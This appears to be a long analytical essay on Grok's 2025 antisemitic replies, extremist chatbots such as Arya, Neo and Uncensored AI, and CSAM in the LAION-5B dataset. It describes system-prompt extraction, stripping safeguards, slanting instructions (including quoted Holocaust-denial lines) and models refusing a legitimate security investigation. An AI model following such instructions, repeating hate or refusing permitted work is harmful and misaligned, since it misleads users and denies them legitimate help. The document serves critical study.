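xAI apologised on 12 July and published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated software that prepares the input for the @grok bot. The update accidentally added a set of old instructions. They remained active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. the next day. xAI had noticed the bad replies that morning, so the bot stayed online for some hours after the company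 knew about them.

The company says it found the cause through ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. It blamed three instructions. One was to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another was to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

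According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce whatever a user had already expressed, including hate speech earlier in the thread. So the extremism came from users' posts, and the instructions made Grok go along with it. An instruction to match the tone of a thread amounts to an instruction to sound like a neo-Nazi when the thread is full of them, though it is harmless when people are discussing baseball.

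xAI deleted the old instructions and reran the bot on simulated versions of the threads that had set it off. It said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model and had affected no other service. It also described the tests it normally runs before changing the bot, but it didn't explain how this update got past them.

### Was it the instructions?

The timing is good evidence for xAI's explanation. The worst replies appeared within a day of the update, and pretraining can't change a model that fast. xAI also froze only the bot's public account, and KEYT reported that people could still talk to Grok in the private tab. If the private version ran on the same model and behaved normally, the parameters alone can't explain the public replies. This evidence would be stronger if someone had given both versions the same threads.

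Grok's political answers also shifted after the earlier, intended changes to its prompt. In a test summarised by The Decoder, The New York Times asked Grok about political violence again after the weekend update, and it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. By 11 July the updates had moved Grok to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. It still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the instructions evidently couldn't override everything the model had learned.

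xAI had used the prompt to shape Grok's answers before. In February 2025 users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at the company, said an employee had added it without approval. It is a useful example of how a system prompt can control the effect of retrieval, since the search may still find the sources while the instruction stops the model from using them. In May, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes, xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt.

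Willison first suspected the published line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI removed on 8 July. Later in July, xAI blamed different instructions, including the line about offending people who are politically correct. That explanation may still be right, but outsiders could not have found those instructions in xAI's published prompts, where the company had promised to show them.

The 16-hour fault doesn't explain all of Grok's antisemitic replies. Before the worst ones, Grok had told users that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood and that critics blame them for subversive themes in films. In May it had expressed doubt that the Nazis murdered six million Jews. These replies were less extreme than the praise of Hitler, and other prompt changes may have caused them, but they suggest a weakness that existed before the July update.

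The software developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it "very credulous" to blame a system prompt, because such a small change can't push other companies' models into Nazism. He offers no test of this claim, and it seems too strong, since Betley's team got GPT-4o to act as an evil assistant by instructing it to be one. That instruction was explicit, though, while xAI's lines only asked for frankness and a matching tone. Willison concludes, more reasonably, that even if the prompt set off the behaviour, xAI had trained its model less carefully than its competitors had.

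### Was it the posts?

xAI's account gives most of the blame for the content to the thread. That fits the replies to neo-Nazis who were trying to provoke Grok, and it fits Musk's remark about compliance. It explains the Steinberg reply less well. By the published accounts, Grok brought up the surname itself, and Engadget says that some Nazi references came without prompting. Grok must have taken the meme from its training data, from a search or from a post that the accounts leave out. Knowing the meme proves little about xAI's data, since most models trained on the web will have seen it.

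Search had a clearer role in a smaller failure the following week, when Grok 4 told users who asked that its surname was MechaHitler. It had no surname, so it searched the internet and found viral jokes about Grok's earlier use of that name, according to xAI's explanation in Willison (2025). xAI had already removed the faulty instructions, and Grok 4 was a new model, but the earlier replies still influenced its answer through the search results.

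Grok 4 also sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what Musk or the company had said. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the system prompt to stop this. The choice of sources can slant an answer even when every retrieved post is genuine and politely worded.

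xAI corrected both faults with more instructions. It told Grok 4 that outside sources can't be trusted about Grok's own identity and that its answers must come from independent analysis. The prompts after the July failure also instruct Grok to assume bias both in the media and on X, as The Decoder notes. These are cheap repairs, but they depend on the model following them every time, and they do nothing about a hateful thread on some other subject.

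### Was it the training data?

Musk blamed training. On the day xAI published its apology, he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, 2025). He promised that the next foundation model would be better. This appears to contradict xAI's statement that the fault was unrelated to the underlying model, but the two may have been discussing different problems. xAI was explaining one day's replies, while Musk was complaining about how hard it is to give a model the politics he wanted without getting another MechaHitler.

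The Intercept also attributes such behaviour to training on social media. It reports that on 9 July, Grok 4 answered "Jews" when someone asked it to name, in one word, the group mainly responsible for mass migration to the West. The faulty instructions were gone by then, so they can't explain the reply. But this is a single answer to a leading question, the one-word limit left no room to dispute the premise, and The Intercept doesn't establish whether Grok searched X first.

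Beacken and Becker (2025), in *Chatbot Grok Doesn’t Glitch—It Reflects X*, argue that Grok repeats antisemitic language already common on X and that Musk's design choices reward provocation. They concede that they have no access to the training data but say they don't need it to understand the problem. They may be right if the aim is to hold xAI responsible, since the company chose both the data and the instructions. But to prevent another failure, engineers need to know whether to retrain the model or delete three lines of its instructions.

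xAI may also have finetuned Grok on provocative posts before Musk's announcement on 4 July, in which case emergent misalignment could have made it more hateful than anyone intended. The announcement came nearly two weeks after his request for "divisive facts", which is enough time for a small finetuning run. No public evidence shows that one took place, and normal behaviour in the private tab would be evidence against it.

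Grok's own explanations don't help establish the cause. When The Independent asked about MechaHitler, Grok first denied using the name. After the newspaper showed it an article, it blamed "unfiltered internet sources like 4chan", according to Richard Hall in *Grok’s Nazi turn is the latest in a long line*. A language model has no record of which documents shaped a particular answer, so its explanation was only a plausible guess.

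All three causes probably acted together. The update made Grok imitate the posts around it, the threads contained hateful posts, and its training had not made it resist imitating them. Removing any one of these causes might have prevented the worst replies. xAI removed the instructions because it could do so in minutes, but they were not necessarily the only fault.

### What retrieved documents do to refusals

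Experiments on other models can separate causes that were combined in the Grok incident. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested how retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers using retrieved documents, affects safety. They asked eleven models, including Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than 5,000 harmful questions, with and without retrieved text.

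The retrieved documents came from Wikipedia, which has far less harmful content than X. Even so, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of the harmful questions with retrieval, compared with 0.3% without it. The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the input.

The documents sometimes contained the dangerous information, but An and colleagues found that a safe model could give an unsafe answer even when the documents were safe. For example, a model can turn a harmless encyclopedia article on how a lock works into advice for a burglar. A model may also start from the documents and add harmful details from its own training.

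Refusal training probably contributes to the problem, because developers mostly teach a model to refuse harmful requests that arrive alone. In a retrieval system, the request comes with pages of text and an instruction to answer from them, so the input looks like an ordinary reading task. The model has been trained much more to complete such tasks than to refuse them. A developer who tests a model without retrieval and then connects it to a search engine may therefore overestimate its safety.

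The result doesn't apply directly to Grok. An's team measured answers to harmful requests, while some of Grok's worst replies followed fairly ordinary questions. The size of the effect also depends on the model, and Llama 3 8B is small and old. But the experiment undermines the idea that harmless sources make retrieval safe, and there is little reason to expect hateful sources to be safer.

Harmful text in the input doesn't always make the answer harmful. Kaplan's prompts full of harmful medical advice did not make Qwen's answers more harmful, at least with reasoning switched on. The result may differ from Grok's because Kaplan didn't tell Qwen to imitate the advice, while Grok had been told to match the tone of what it read. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving one model the same hateful thread with and without such an instruction.

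### What training on X posts does

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four existing language models on real posts from X, then tested their reasoning, safety and ability to use long texts. The title refers to the popular idea that trivial online content dulls the mind.

The researchers defined junk in two ways. The first definition covered short, popular posts, which they compared with longer, less popular ones. The second covered low-quality content, such as sensational claims and clickbait. The junk and comparison datasets both came from X and had the same number of tokens. The researchers trained models on each in the same way, so only the kind of post differed.

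The researchers also mixed the two kinds of post in different proportions, and performance fell as the share of junk rose. The table shows results for the lowest and highest shares of junk under the first definition. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions, which the model answered after writing out its reasoning. In the other test, the model had to find the most common words in a long list.

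| Test | No junk | All junk |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, with written reasoning | 74.9 | 57.2 |
| Common words in a long list | 84.4 | 52.3 |

Most of the additional mistakes came from models that cut their reasoning short or skipped it. This makes sense because popular short posts rarely show the steps behind their conclusions. The models also became less safe and scored higher on personality tests for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. Those tests were designed for people, so it is safer to read the scores as a change in how the models write than as evidence of a disorder.

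A post's popularity predicted the damage better than its length did, so a company that chose training posts by likes and reposts might pick the most harmful ones. Further training on instructions and clean text repaired only part of the damage.

The study makes it plausible that careless training on X could weaken Grok, but it doesn't show that it did. The junk posts weren't selected for hatred, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would lead a chatbot to praise Hitler. The models were also much smaller than Grok. In the harshest condition, the added training used only junk posts, whereas xAI would mix posts with much other text, in proportions it hasn't published. A gradual decline in reasoning is also very different from an overnight change in a chatbot's behavior.

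### What outsiders can't check

A fair test of the July failure would use the exact model running on 8 July. Engineers would give it the same threads with and without the old instructions, then repeat both runs with the hateful posts replaced by ordinary ones. Comparing the four results would show how much the instructions and the posts each contributed, and whether they were much worse together. Running the same inputs through another company's model would test Bicking's claim that only Grok could have behaved this way.

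xAI seems to have done part of this in its ablations, but it published only the conclusion. It didn't report how often Grok produced hateful replies with each line removed. Outsiders also don't know what a search returned before a given reply, or whether xAI had finetuned the model that summer. A screenshot of a reply omits most of its input, and as Stelzer's trick showed, a single unnoticed post can determine the answer.

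xAI published Grok's prompts in response to the May incident and promised in July to add the new version. The company, now called SpaceXAI, last updated the prompt collection on its GitHub page on 18 November 2025, though it updated other projects there in September 2026. It seems much more likely that the company has stopped publishing changes than that it has left Grok's instructions unchanged for ten months. In July 2025, Willison had recommended that the collection update automatically whenever xAI changed a prompt.

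### Regulators and the use of X posts

European regulators have looked mainly at whether X may use people's posts to train Grok, a privacy question. Those inquiries began before Grok's July replies about Hitler and are unrelated to them. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over the replies, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content.

The Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead EU data regulator for X because the company has its EU operations in Ireland. In 2024 the commission went to court to restrict X's use of Europeans' data for AI. X agreed to stop training on data it had collected before users could opt out, and the commission dropped the case after X accepted the limits permanently, according to Reuters' *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data*.

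Switzerland's data protection commissioner (FDPIC) finished an informal examination of the same practice in March 2025. The FDPIC's *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025) accepts the opt-out that X introduced in July 2024 as sufficient under Swiss law and adds that users share responsibility for using the available settings. This is a little generous to X, since X includes everyone by default and many people will never open those settings.

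On 11 April 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts by users in the EU and the wider European Economic Area to train Grok. It is examining whether X used the personal data in those posts lawfully and whether it was open enough about doing so. The Commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the announcement of the inquiry among the year's events. The Commission does not appear to have published a decision by late 2026.

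The regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its global revenue, but collecting the fine might take years. The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) reports that the regulator had imposed more than €4 billion in fines since 2018 and collected less than €20 million, because companies appeal almost every decision. In February 2026, the regulator had five large investigations into X under way, on various subjects.

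The newest dispute concerns Grok Bot, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users. From late October 2026, X collected personal data about people other than the agent's users through the agent and used it for training. UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*, relaying a report by Politico Europe, gives the example of holiday photos that someone shares with a friend who uses the agent. The person in the photos may never have used Grok and has had no chance to opt out.

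The Irish regulator objected to Grok's training, and X confirmed that it had stopped. *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* (Gerke, 2026) describes this as a suspension for now. The regulator is still trying to establish what happened and is also talking to another technology company, which it hasn't named, about similar plans.

Even a ruling that X broke the law in training Grok might not stop hateful posts from reaching the chatbot. The 2025 inquiry covers personal data used in training, but the posts that xAI blamed for the July failure reached Grok through the threads it was answering. An opt-out also depends on each author choosing to use it, and there is no reason to think that people who post hatred are especially likely to do so.

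## Chatbots built on conspiracy and extremist material

xAI apologised for Grok's praise of Hitler and blamed a faulty update. Andrew Torba, the head of the far-right social network Gab, welcomed it. In an email quoted in Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI*, he told Gab's users that his own chatbot, Arya, works this way "not as a temporary bug, but as a foundational feature".

Arya is one of several chatbots designed to promote conspiracy theories or extremist views. An operator can finetune a model on chosen material, write the views into its system prompt, or remove the safeguards that make it refuse. The Moderate Voice's *Grok’s antisemitic rant shows how generative AI can be weaponized* points out that developers use some of the same techniques, such as selecting training data and writing system prompts, to make models safe.

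A chatbot's answers alone rarely reveal which technique its operator used. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Modi and colleagues got many major chatbots to spread false claims about vaccines and cancer diets just by prompting them.

### Neo and Enoch

Mike Adams runs the company Brighteon and Natural News, a website that publishes conspiracy theories and articles on alternative medicine. In December 2023 he announced a free chatbot that people could download and run on their own computers, where no technology company could censor it. He planned to build it on open-source models, using millions of documents by more than 1,000 authors on nutrition, herbs and alternative medicine. Respectful Insolence's *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023) quotes the announcement at length.

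The result was Neo, also called Neo-LLM. According to VICE, Adams describes its data as "the world's largest curated collection" of content that search engines and other language models censor or leave out. In *Conspiracy Theorists Are Creating Special AIs to Agree With Their Bizarre Delusions*, Tangermann cites a June 2025 report by the Australian news site Crikey that the data included over 100,000 Natural News articles. That is far fewer than millions of documents, though both figures could be right if the articles are only part of the collection. No outsider seems to have checked.

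David Gorski, the surgeon who writes Respectful Insolence, doubted that millions of documents were enough to build a chatbot. He also suspected that Adams might relabel an old search engine as AI. His first doubt would be reasonable if Adams had meant to pretrain a model from scratch, but finetuning an existing model takes much less text. OpenAI's researchers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by finetuning it on 6,000 bad answers, so 100,000 articles should be plenty to change what an open model says about vaccines.

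The published accounts of Neo leave out whether Adams's team turned the articles into questions and answers. This matters a lot because a model finetuned on raw articles would mostly write more articles, as GPT-4chan did with forum threads.

There is also little independent evidence of how Neo behaves. In *How Conspiracy Theorists Found Their AI Soulmate*, Kremidas-Courtney (2025) writes that it never corrects falsehoods and helps users draft anti-vaccine petitions. The article is an opinion piece arguing that the law should judge such chatbots partly by their training data, and it reports no tests. The claim that Neo never corrects falsehoods is a strong one, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

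Training data is still the most likely cause of the views in Neo's answers, given Adams's own account. This would be easy to check because Neo can be downloaded. A researcher could ask Neo and the open model it came from the same questions, without system prompts. Any consistent difference would come from the finetuning.

Brighteon says its second chatbot, Enoch, was also finetuned on Adams's collection. The reports on Neo don't cover Enoch, so accounts of its training data and behavior depend even more on the company's own claims.

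### Arya's instructions

Torba began arguing for a Gab chatbot in January 2023. He wrote that every AI system Gab had tried showed a "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview", and proposed a system without "hate speech" filters, according to Daily Dot's *'Based AI'*. A year later Gab opened a chatbot platform, which soon offered 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler and the default, Arya.

WIRED's David Gilbert prompted Gab's chatbot Arya to reveal its instructions, which he published in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*. They included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and "You are against vaccines." Other instructions were to believe that the 2020 US election was rigged and that climate change is a scam, and to treat as valid the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are replacing white populations with immigrants.

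Chatbots do not reliably describe their own training, but they can copy out a system prompt because it is part of their input, though they may omit or garble a line. Torba's reply to WIRED, as quoted in ReadWrite's *Gab's 91 chatbots spout extremist rhetoric*, defended the platform without disputing the list.

The evidence about Arya's training data is much weaker. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, which campaigns against antisemitism, says that Gab trained the model on posts from its network, but says in the next paragraph that there is no public information about how Gab trained or finetuned it. Gab may well have trained Arya on these posts, but the instructions are the only documented cause of its behavior, and they would be enough to explain it if the underlying model followed them.

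### Arya on X

On 12 July 2025, four days after Grok's worst replies, Gab invited X users to tag Arya in their posts, as they could already tag Grok. Over the next few weeks, Blue Square Alliance Against Hate counted more than 92,000 posts that tagged Arya and over 56,000 replies. The replies included claims that Jews control the media and that the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 was a false flag.

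About a quarter of Arya's posts were about antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel, the subjects that the alliance tracks. This figure counts posts by subject, so the share of hateful replies could be higher or lower. Gab also influenced the conversation by asking X users for their favourite conspiracy theory or most controversial opinion.

The alliance credits the account with over 9 million impressions, but its impression figures need caution because it also credits Grok with 45 trillion impressions from 44 million posts. That is about a million per post, which can't be right. The tag counts are more believable, and by that measure Arya was tagged far less than Grok, even allowing for Grok's count covering several months.

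X banned the account later that summer, according to Fandom Pulse's *X Bans Gab AI After It Gives Information On Bank Nationalization*. The article, which sides with Gab, says the ban followed a post about Nazi Germany in 1933. Its explanation of X's reasons relies partly on Grok, which is not an authoritative source on its owner's decisions. Torba said that Gab had contacted X and that people could still use the chatbot on Gab's own site. It is unclear whether X later restored the account.

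Gab has continued to promote Arya. *A.I. Hall of Horrors*, a sympathetic blog post by deepd1ve that was online in July 2026, describes a promotional page on which Gab uses a Washington Post political bias test to compare Arya's answers with those of mainstream models. The questions cover matters such as police funding and the Electoral College, which Arya defended on conventional conservative grounds. Answers to such questions can't show whether Arya still has its 2024 instructions about the Holocaust, and there seems to be no recent public test that does.

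### Uncensored AI and the screenshots

The chatbot Uncensored AI promises users "unfiltered information". Jason Dick and Troy Weber founded it in Omaha in February 2023, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In 2026 NewsGuard found that the chatbot had spread several false claims, including that Israeli agents killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and that Donald Trump staged attempts on his own life. Thomas and Schumann report these findings in *Uncensored AI* and add their own tests for Euronews.

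When asked about conspiracy theories common in Europe, the chatbot usually endorsed them. It called the great replacement a "documented policy" of the EU and said the EU rigs elections in its member states. When asked whether the Holocaust was real, it called the Holocaust a lie. But it sometimes gave a more thoughtful answer to a question it had previously answered with a conspiracy theory.

That inconsistency matters because influencers used single answers as evidence. Sulaiman Ahmed asked the chatbot who it thought had killed Kirk, and posted a screenshot in which it blamed Israeli intelligence. Mike Engleman posted a screenshot about a Democratic plot to rig the 2020 election, and Matt Wallace shared the chatbot's suggestion that a government programme was linked to two of the attempts on Trump. A screenshot doesn't show what the user had typed earlier or how many times they asked before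 getting the answer they wanted. Even a fairly obtained first answer would not be evidence about a murder, because the chatbot had not investigated anything.

The product's name suggests that its operators only removed a model's safeguards, which could explain why it will discuss anything but doesn't explain these answers very well. In September 2025, the Anti-Defamation League tested 17 ordinary open models with prompts that included a request for a compelling case that the Holocaust didn't happen. Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025) reports that the models produced Holocaust denial in about 14% of cases. Removing their safeguards would probably raise that figure, because more of them would comply with such requests.

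But Thomas and Schumann asked a plain question rather than requesting denial. A model that has only lost its refusals should usually answer, as most of its training text does, that the Holocaust happened. Something else was probably pushing Uncensored AI towards denial. The swearing and lines such as "Wake up, sheep" would fit a system prompt that tells the model to play a character, which is the easiest way to get this effect. Finetuning could produce it too. The operators did not reply to Euronews, so which method they used is a guess.

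### A model with its safeguards removed

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, reported in October 2026 that a self-described National Socialist was selling access to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The price was $14.88, a reference to neo-Nazi number codes. The model answered questions about explosives and toxins and produced a tribute to a terrorist.

Removing the safeguards explains the dangerous answers but not the tribute. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* quotes the organisation's director, Adam Hadley, as saying that the seller gave the model a persona, which would explain the tribute. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, which draws on WIRED's coverage, says that the seller used an altered model to train his own chatbot. If both are right, he combined all three techniques. But people also use "train" loosely to mean setting up a chatbot, so he may only have written instructions.

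### How mainstream chatbots answer

A study by FitzGerald and colleagues provides a baseline. In late 2024 they tested seven chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and Grok, on nine conspiracy theories. They wrote 5 to 15 questions about each theory in the voice of someone casually curious. Some questions were neutral ("What are chemtrails?") and others assumed the theory was true ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?").

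The chatbots usually described the theory, called it a conspiracy theory and gave facts against it. They countered the theory in 73% of their answers to neutral questions and 78% of those to leading ones. Perplexity was the most consistent. Grok's "Fun Mode", which xAI has since withdrawn, was the worst, and often treated a theory and its refutation as equally credible. Most of the chatbots also did this with theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

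Two of the theories also came up in the tests of Uncensored AI. The mainstream chatbots regularly countered the great replacement theory with facts and expressed disapproval of it more often than of most other theories. They were less firm about the claim, then only a few months old, that Trump had staged an attempt on his life.

The comparison is rough because Euronews's journalists did not use the same questions or publish a success rate, and the models in the 2024 study are now old. FitzGerald's team also used scripted questions and did not argue with a chatbot over many turns, as a committed believer might.

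Mainstream chatbots do worse on recent news. In January 2026, 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims about topics in the news more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The day after Kirk's murder, Perplexity's X account posted that he was still alive, according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025). Such errors should become rarer as reliable reports accumulate, whereas Arya's instructions about the Holocaust contradicted decades of evidence.

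### Are mainstream models censored?

The operators say mainstream models hide information and theirs don't. The complaint is partly true, since Gemini gave stock replies to 36 of the questions in FitzGerald's study, mostly on politics, and told users to try Google Search. The researchers concluded that Google had deliberately made it avoid risk on such topics. They also warn that refusing to engage may send a curious user to a worse source.

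Refusals can obstruct legitimate work too. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that a model without safeguards is not necessarily harmful (*Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*). When Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its own servers, advanced closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack and refused to help, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead.

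Political slant is a separate complaint. In early 2023 ChatGPT declined to write a positive poem about Trump but wrote one about Joe Biden. This kind of test is fair because only the name changes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working to make its default settings more neutral. More recently, the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, asked chatbots to name a recent assassination motivated by right-wing ideology, and several named Kirk's. That was a serious error, but the question was worded as if there were an example to find. The result would be better evidence of slant if the same chatbots handled a matching question about left-wing ideology more carefully.

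Vice President JD Vance made the broader accusation in a speech in Alabama that the makers of AI models "will filter the information they want you to see." The New Republic's *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* replies that there is "zero evidence" of companies secretly putting their ideology into their chatbots. This goes too far the other way, because a model can lean one way without anyone planning it, and the poem suggests that ChatGPT once did.

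The chatbots in the baseline study described the conspiracy theories in most of their answers and then disagreed with them, so none of this supports the claim that mainstream models conceal such theories. Gemini's silence wasn't clearly partisan either, because the researchers link it to questions about whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election, a theory that appeals mainly to his opponents.

The alternatives also restrict what users hear. Gab had dictated Arya's position on vaccines and ordered it always to say "illegal aliens" instead of "undocumented immigrants", although Torba called the platform "unbiased and uncensored" because it allows various views. Adams calls his collection "curated", which means someone chose what to leave out. A merely uncensored model would present the case for and against a theory and give weight to the evidence, but neither Gab's instructions nor a collection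 of Natural News articles seems designed to achieve that.

### How many people use them, and with what effect

Nobody outside these companies appears to know how many people use their chatbots. Neo's download count is unknown, though its promotional videos had tens of thousands of views by mid-2025. A few enthusiasts could account for many of Arya's tags and replies on X. The three influencers who shared Uncensored AI's answers had 3.4 million followers between them, but that figure is a poor guide to how many people saw the posts or tried the chatbot. Apart from the neo-Nazi's chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that extremists were using the models it tested.

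In experiments with more than 2,000 people, talking to a chatbot that gave factual rebuttals weakened belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. A chatbot that argues for a theory might strengthen belief in much the same way, but these results can't show by how much, because true evidence may be more persuasive than invented evidence.

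The audience would also be different. People who download Neo or pay for Gab's chatbot probably already agree with much of what these chatbots say, so using them may do more to harden their views than to convert them. People who see a screenshot on X may be less committed, but they read a single answer instead of having a conversation. The reporting on these products doesn't include what users believed before and after using them. Measuring that would require an experiment that asked people about their beliefs, randomly assigned them to Neo, the model it came from or no chatbot, and asked them again some weeks later.

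## Child abuse images: who may expose a model to illegal data

The chatbot operators in the last section could mostly use whatever data they chose, even if it was false or hateful. But possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime, so a developer needs legal authority before training a model on them. In the UK, this applies to AI-generated images as well as photographs, according to the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

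### The images in LAION-5B

The question became urgent in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse on the internet, reported that the public dataset LAION-5B included links to suspected child abuse images. The non-profit organisation LAION had compiled the dataset and included these links by accident. Each of the dataset's more than five billion entries pairs a link to an image on the web with a short text, and developers had used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

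The researchers relied mainly on hashing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). A hash is a short code that software computes from an image. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes for images they have identified as illegal, so software can look for matches without anyone opening the picture. Resizing an image completely changes an ordinary hash, so investigators also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same after small changes. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the researchers did not view the images themselves, and that child protection specialists confirmed matches where they could.

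404 Media reported that the team found 3,226 suspected images and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The confirmed figure is probably too low, because the team checked only part of the dataset and hash lists contain only images already found. Even the 3,226 suspected images amount to about one in every 1.8 million entries in the dataset.

LAION filtered the dataset for illegal content before publishing it, and pointed out in its safety statement that it distributed only links. But 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders acknowledged that some illegal material might have got through. LAION had reason to expect the problem, though it did not deliberately include the images.

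The links mattered because a developer had to download the pictures to train on them. David Thiel, who led the Stanford study, told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset "absolutely" had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures. Whether having them was a crime would depend partly on what the developer knew.

Google had been more careful with a LAION dataset. Fortune (2023) reports that Google trained its image generator, Imagen, on the data, then decided in 2022 not to release the model after an audit of the dataset found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

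### Withdrawal and the cleaned reissue

LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023. On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) announced a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, cleaned with help from Stanford, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove abuse images online. These partners supplied lists of hashes for known images and links, so LAION could delete matching entries without handling the images.

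LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported as confirmed, according to Data Phoenix. About 5.5 billion entries remained. The Decoder calls 2,236 an upper limit on the links that might lead to abuse images, because many of them had probably stopped working. That limit covers only material on the partners' lists, because matching cannot find images that no one has identified. LAION removed about 1,000 fewer links than Stanford had considered suspicious, so some of the unconfirmed links may remain in the dataset.

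People with an old copy of the dataset can compare it with the new version and delete the entries that were removed, but this does not change a model already trained on them. Stanford had recommended that developers retire such models and stop distributing them "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Around the time of the reissue, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. As with GPT-4chan, removing the official page did not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

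### Why clean data is not enough

During training, an image generator learns which visual features go with which words, and it can memorise a picture that appears many times. A model trained on abuse images may therefore reproduce aspects of a real victim's likeness.

A generator can also combine things it learned separately. For example, a model trained on pictures of armchairs and avocados can draw an avocado-shaped armchair, even if no training picture showed one. Similarly, a model trained on separate, lawful pictures of children and of adult sexual content may be able to produce an illegal image. An earlier report, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM* (child sexual abuse material), found that people were making abuse images with the same open models and techniques that others used for realistic adult content.

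This limits what cleaning can achieve, because a developer could delete every illegal image and still train a model that can produce new ones. In this respect the images are more like hate speech than specialised virology. A more effective filter would remove one of the lawful ingredients. Ordinary pictures of children are too common and too useful to remove entirely, so adult sexual content is the obvious choice. LAION published a second version of its new dataset, called "research-safe", with more of the sexual content removed.

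It isn't clear how much the illegal images in LAION-5B affected the models trained on it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) cautioned that the images did not necessarily add much to what a model could already produce by combining concepts, though he thought they probably had some influence. Training the same model with and without the images would test this, but almost nobody could do that legally.

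Finetuning further weakens the protection that comes from cleaning pretraining data. The UK government's factsheet describes offenders training ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Gupta (2024) points out that easy-to-use software lets anyone with a laptop finetune an image generator. Cleaning is still worth doing because it stops developers from copying images of real victims and removes one source of a model's ability to generate abuse images, but an open-weight generator with clean pretraining data is not necessarily safe.

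### Training detectors

Hash matching can't recognise a newly made image, and image generators can make unlimited new ones. Finding them requires a classifier that judges an image by its content, and training one normally requires examples of abuse images.

Police forces and a few child protection bodies may lawfully hold those examples. The UK's Home Office runs the Child Abuse Image Database, which contains millions of files from police investigations. Its best-documented use is matching known files. Border officers can scan a phone for them in about 15 seconds, and the software reports a match without showing the officers the picture. The government acknowledges that the scan misses anything not yet in the database.

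An outside developer can train a classifier on an authorised body's collection of child abuse images by running its software on that body's computers and taking away only the finished classifier. Bloomfield and colleagues propose much the same arrangement for dangerous biological data. In the United States, the child safety organisation Thorn says it trained its classifier partly on data from the national centre that receives reports of abuse images.

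Developers can also avoid using illegal images by training one classifier to recognise sexual content in pictures of adults and another to estimate age, then flagging images that appear both to be sexual and to show a child. Monash University and the Australian Federal Police have asked adults to donate ordinary photographs from their own childhoods for research of this kind. Such a detector needs no special licence, but it is likely to make more mistakes because it has not been trained on real abuse images.

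Like DarkBERT, a detector can't produce the material it was trained on, though its makers still have reason to keep it from offenders. Independent researchers have trouble checking a detector's accuracy because most of them can't legally possess a realistic test set.

### The UK testing defence

Testing an image generator creates a different legal problem, because a model that fails the test produces an illegal image. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, writes that most companies have therefore relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". A company might check whether its model produces sexual images of adults and infer whether it could also produce sexual images of children. But this test wouldn't show whether any safeguard specific to images of children works.

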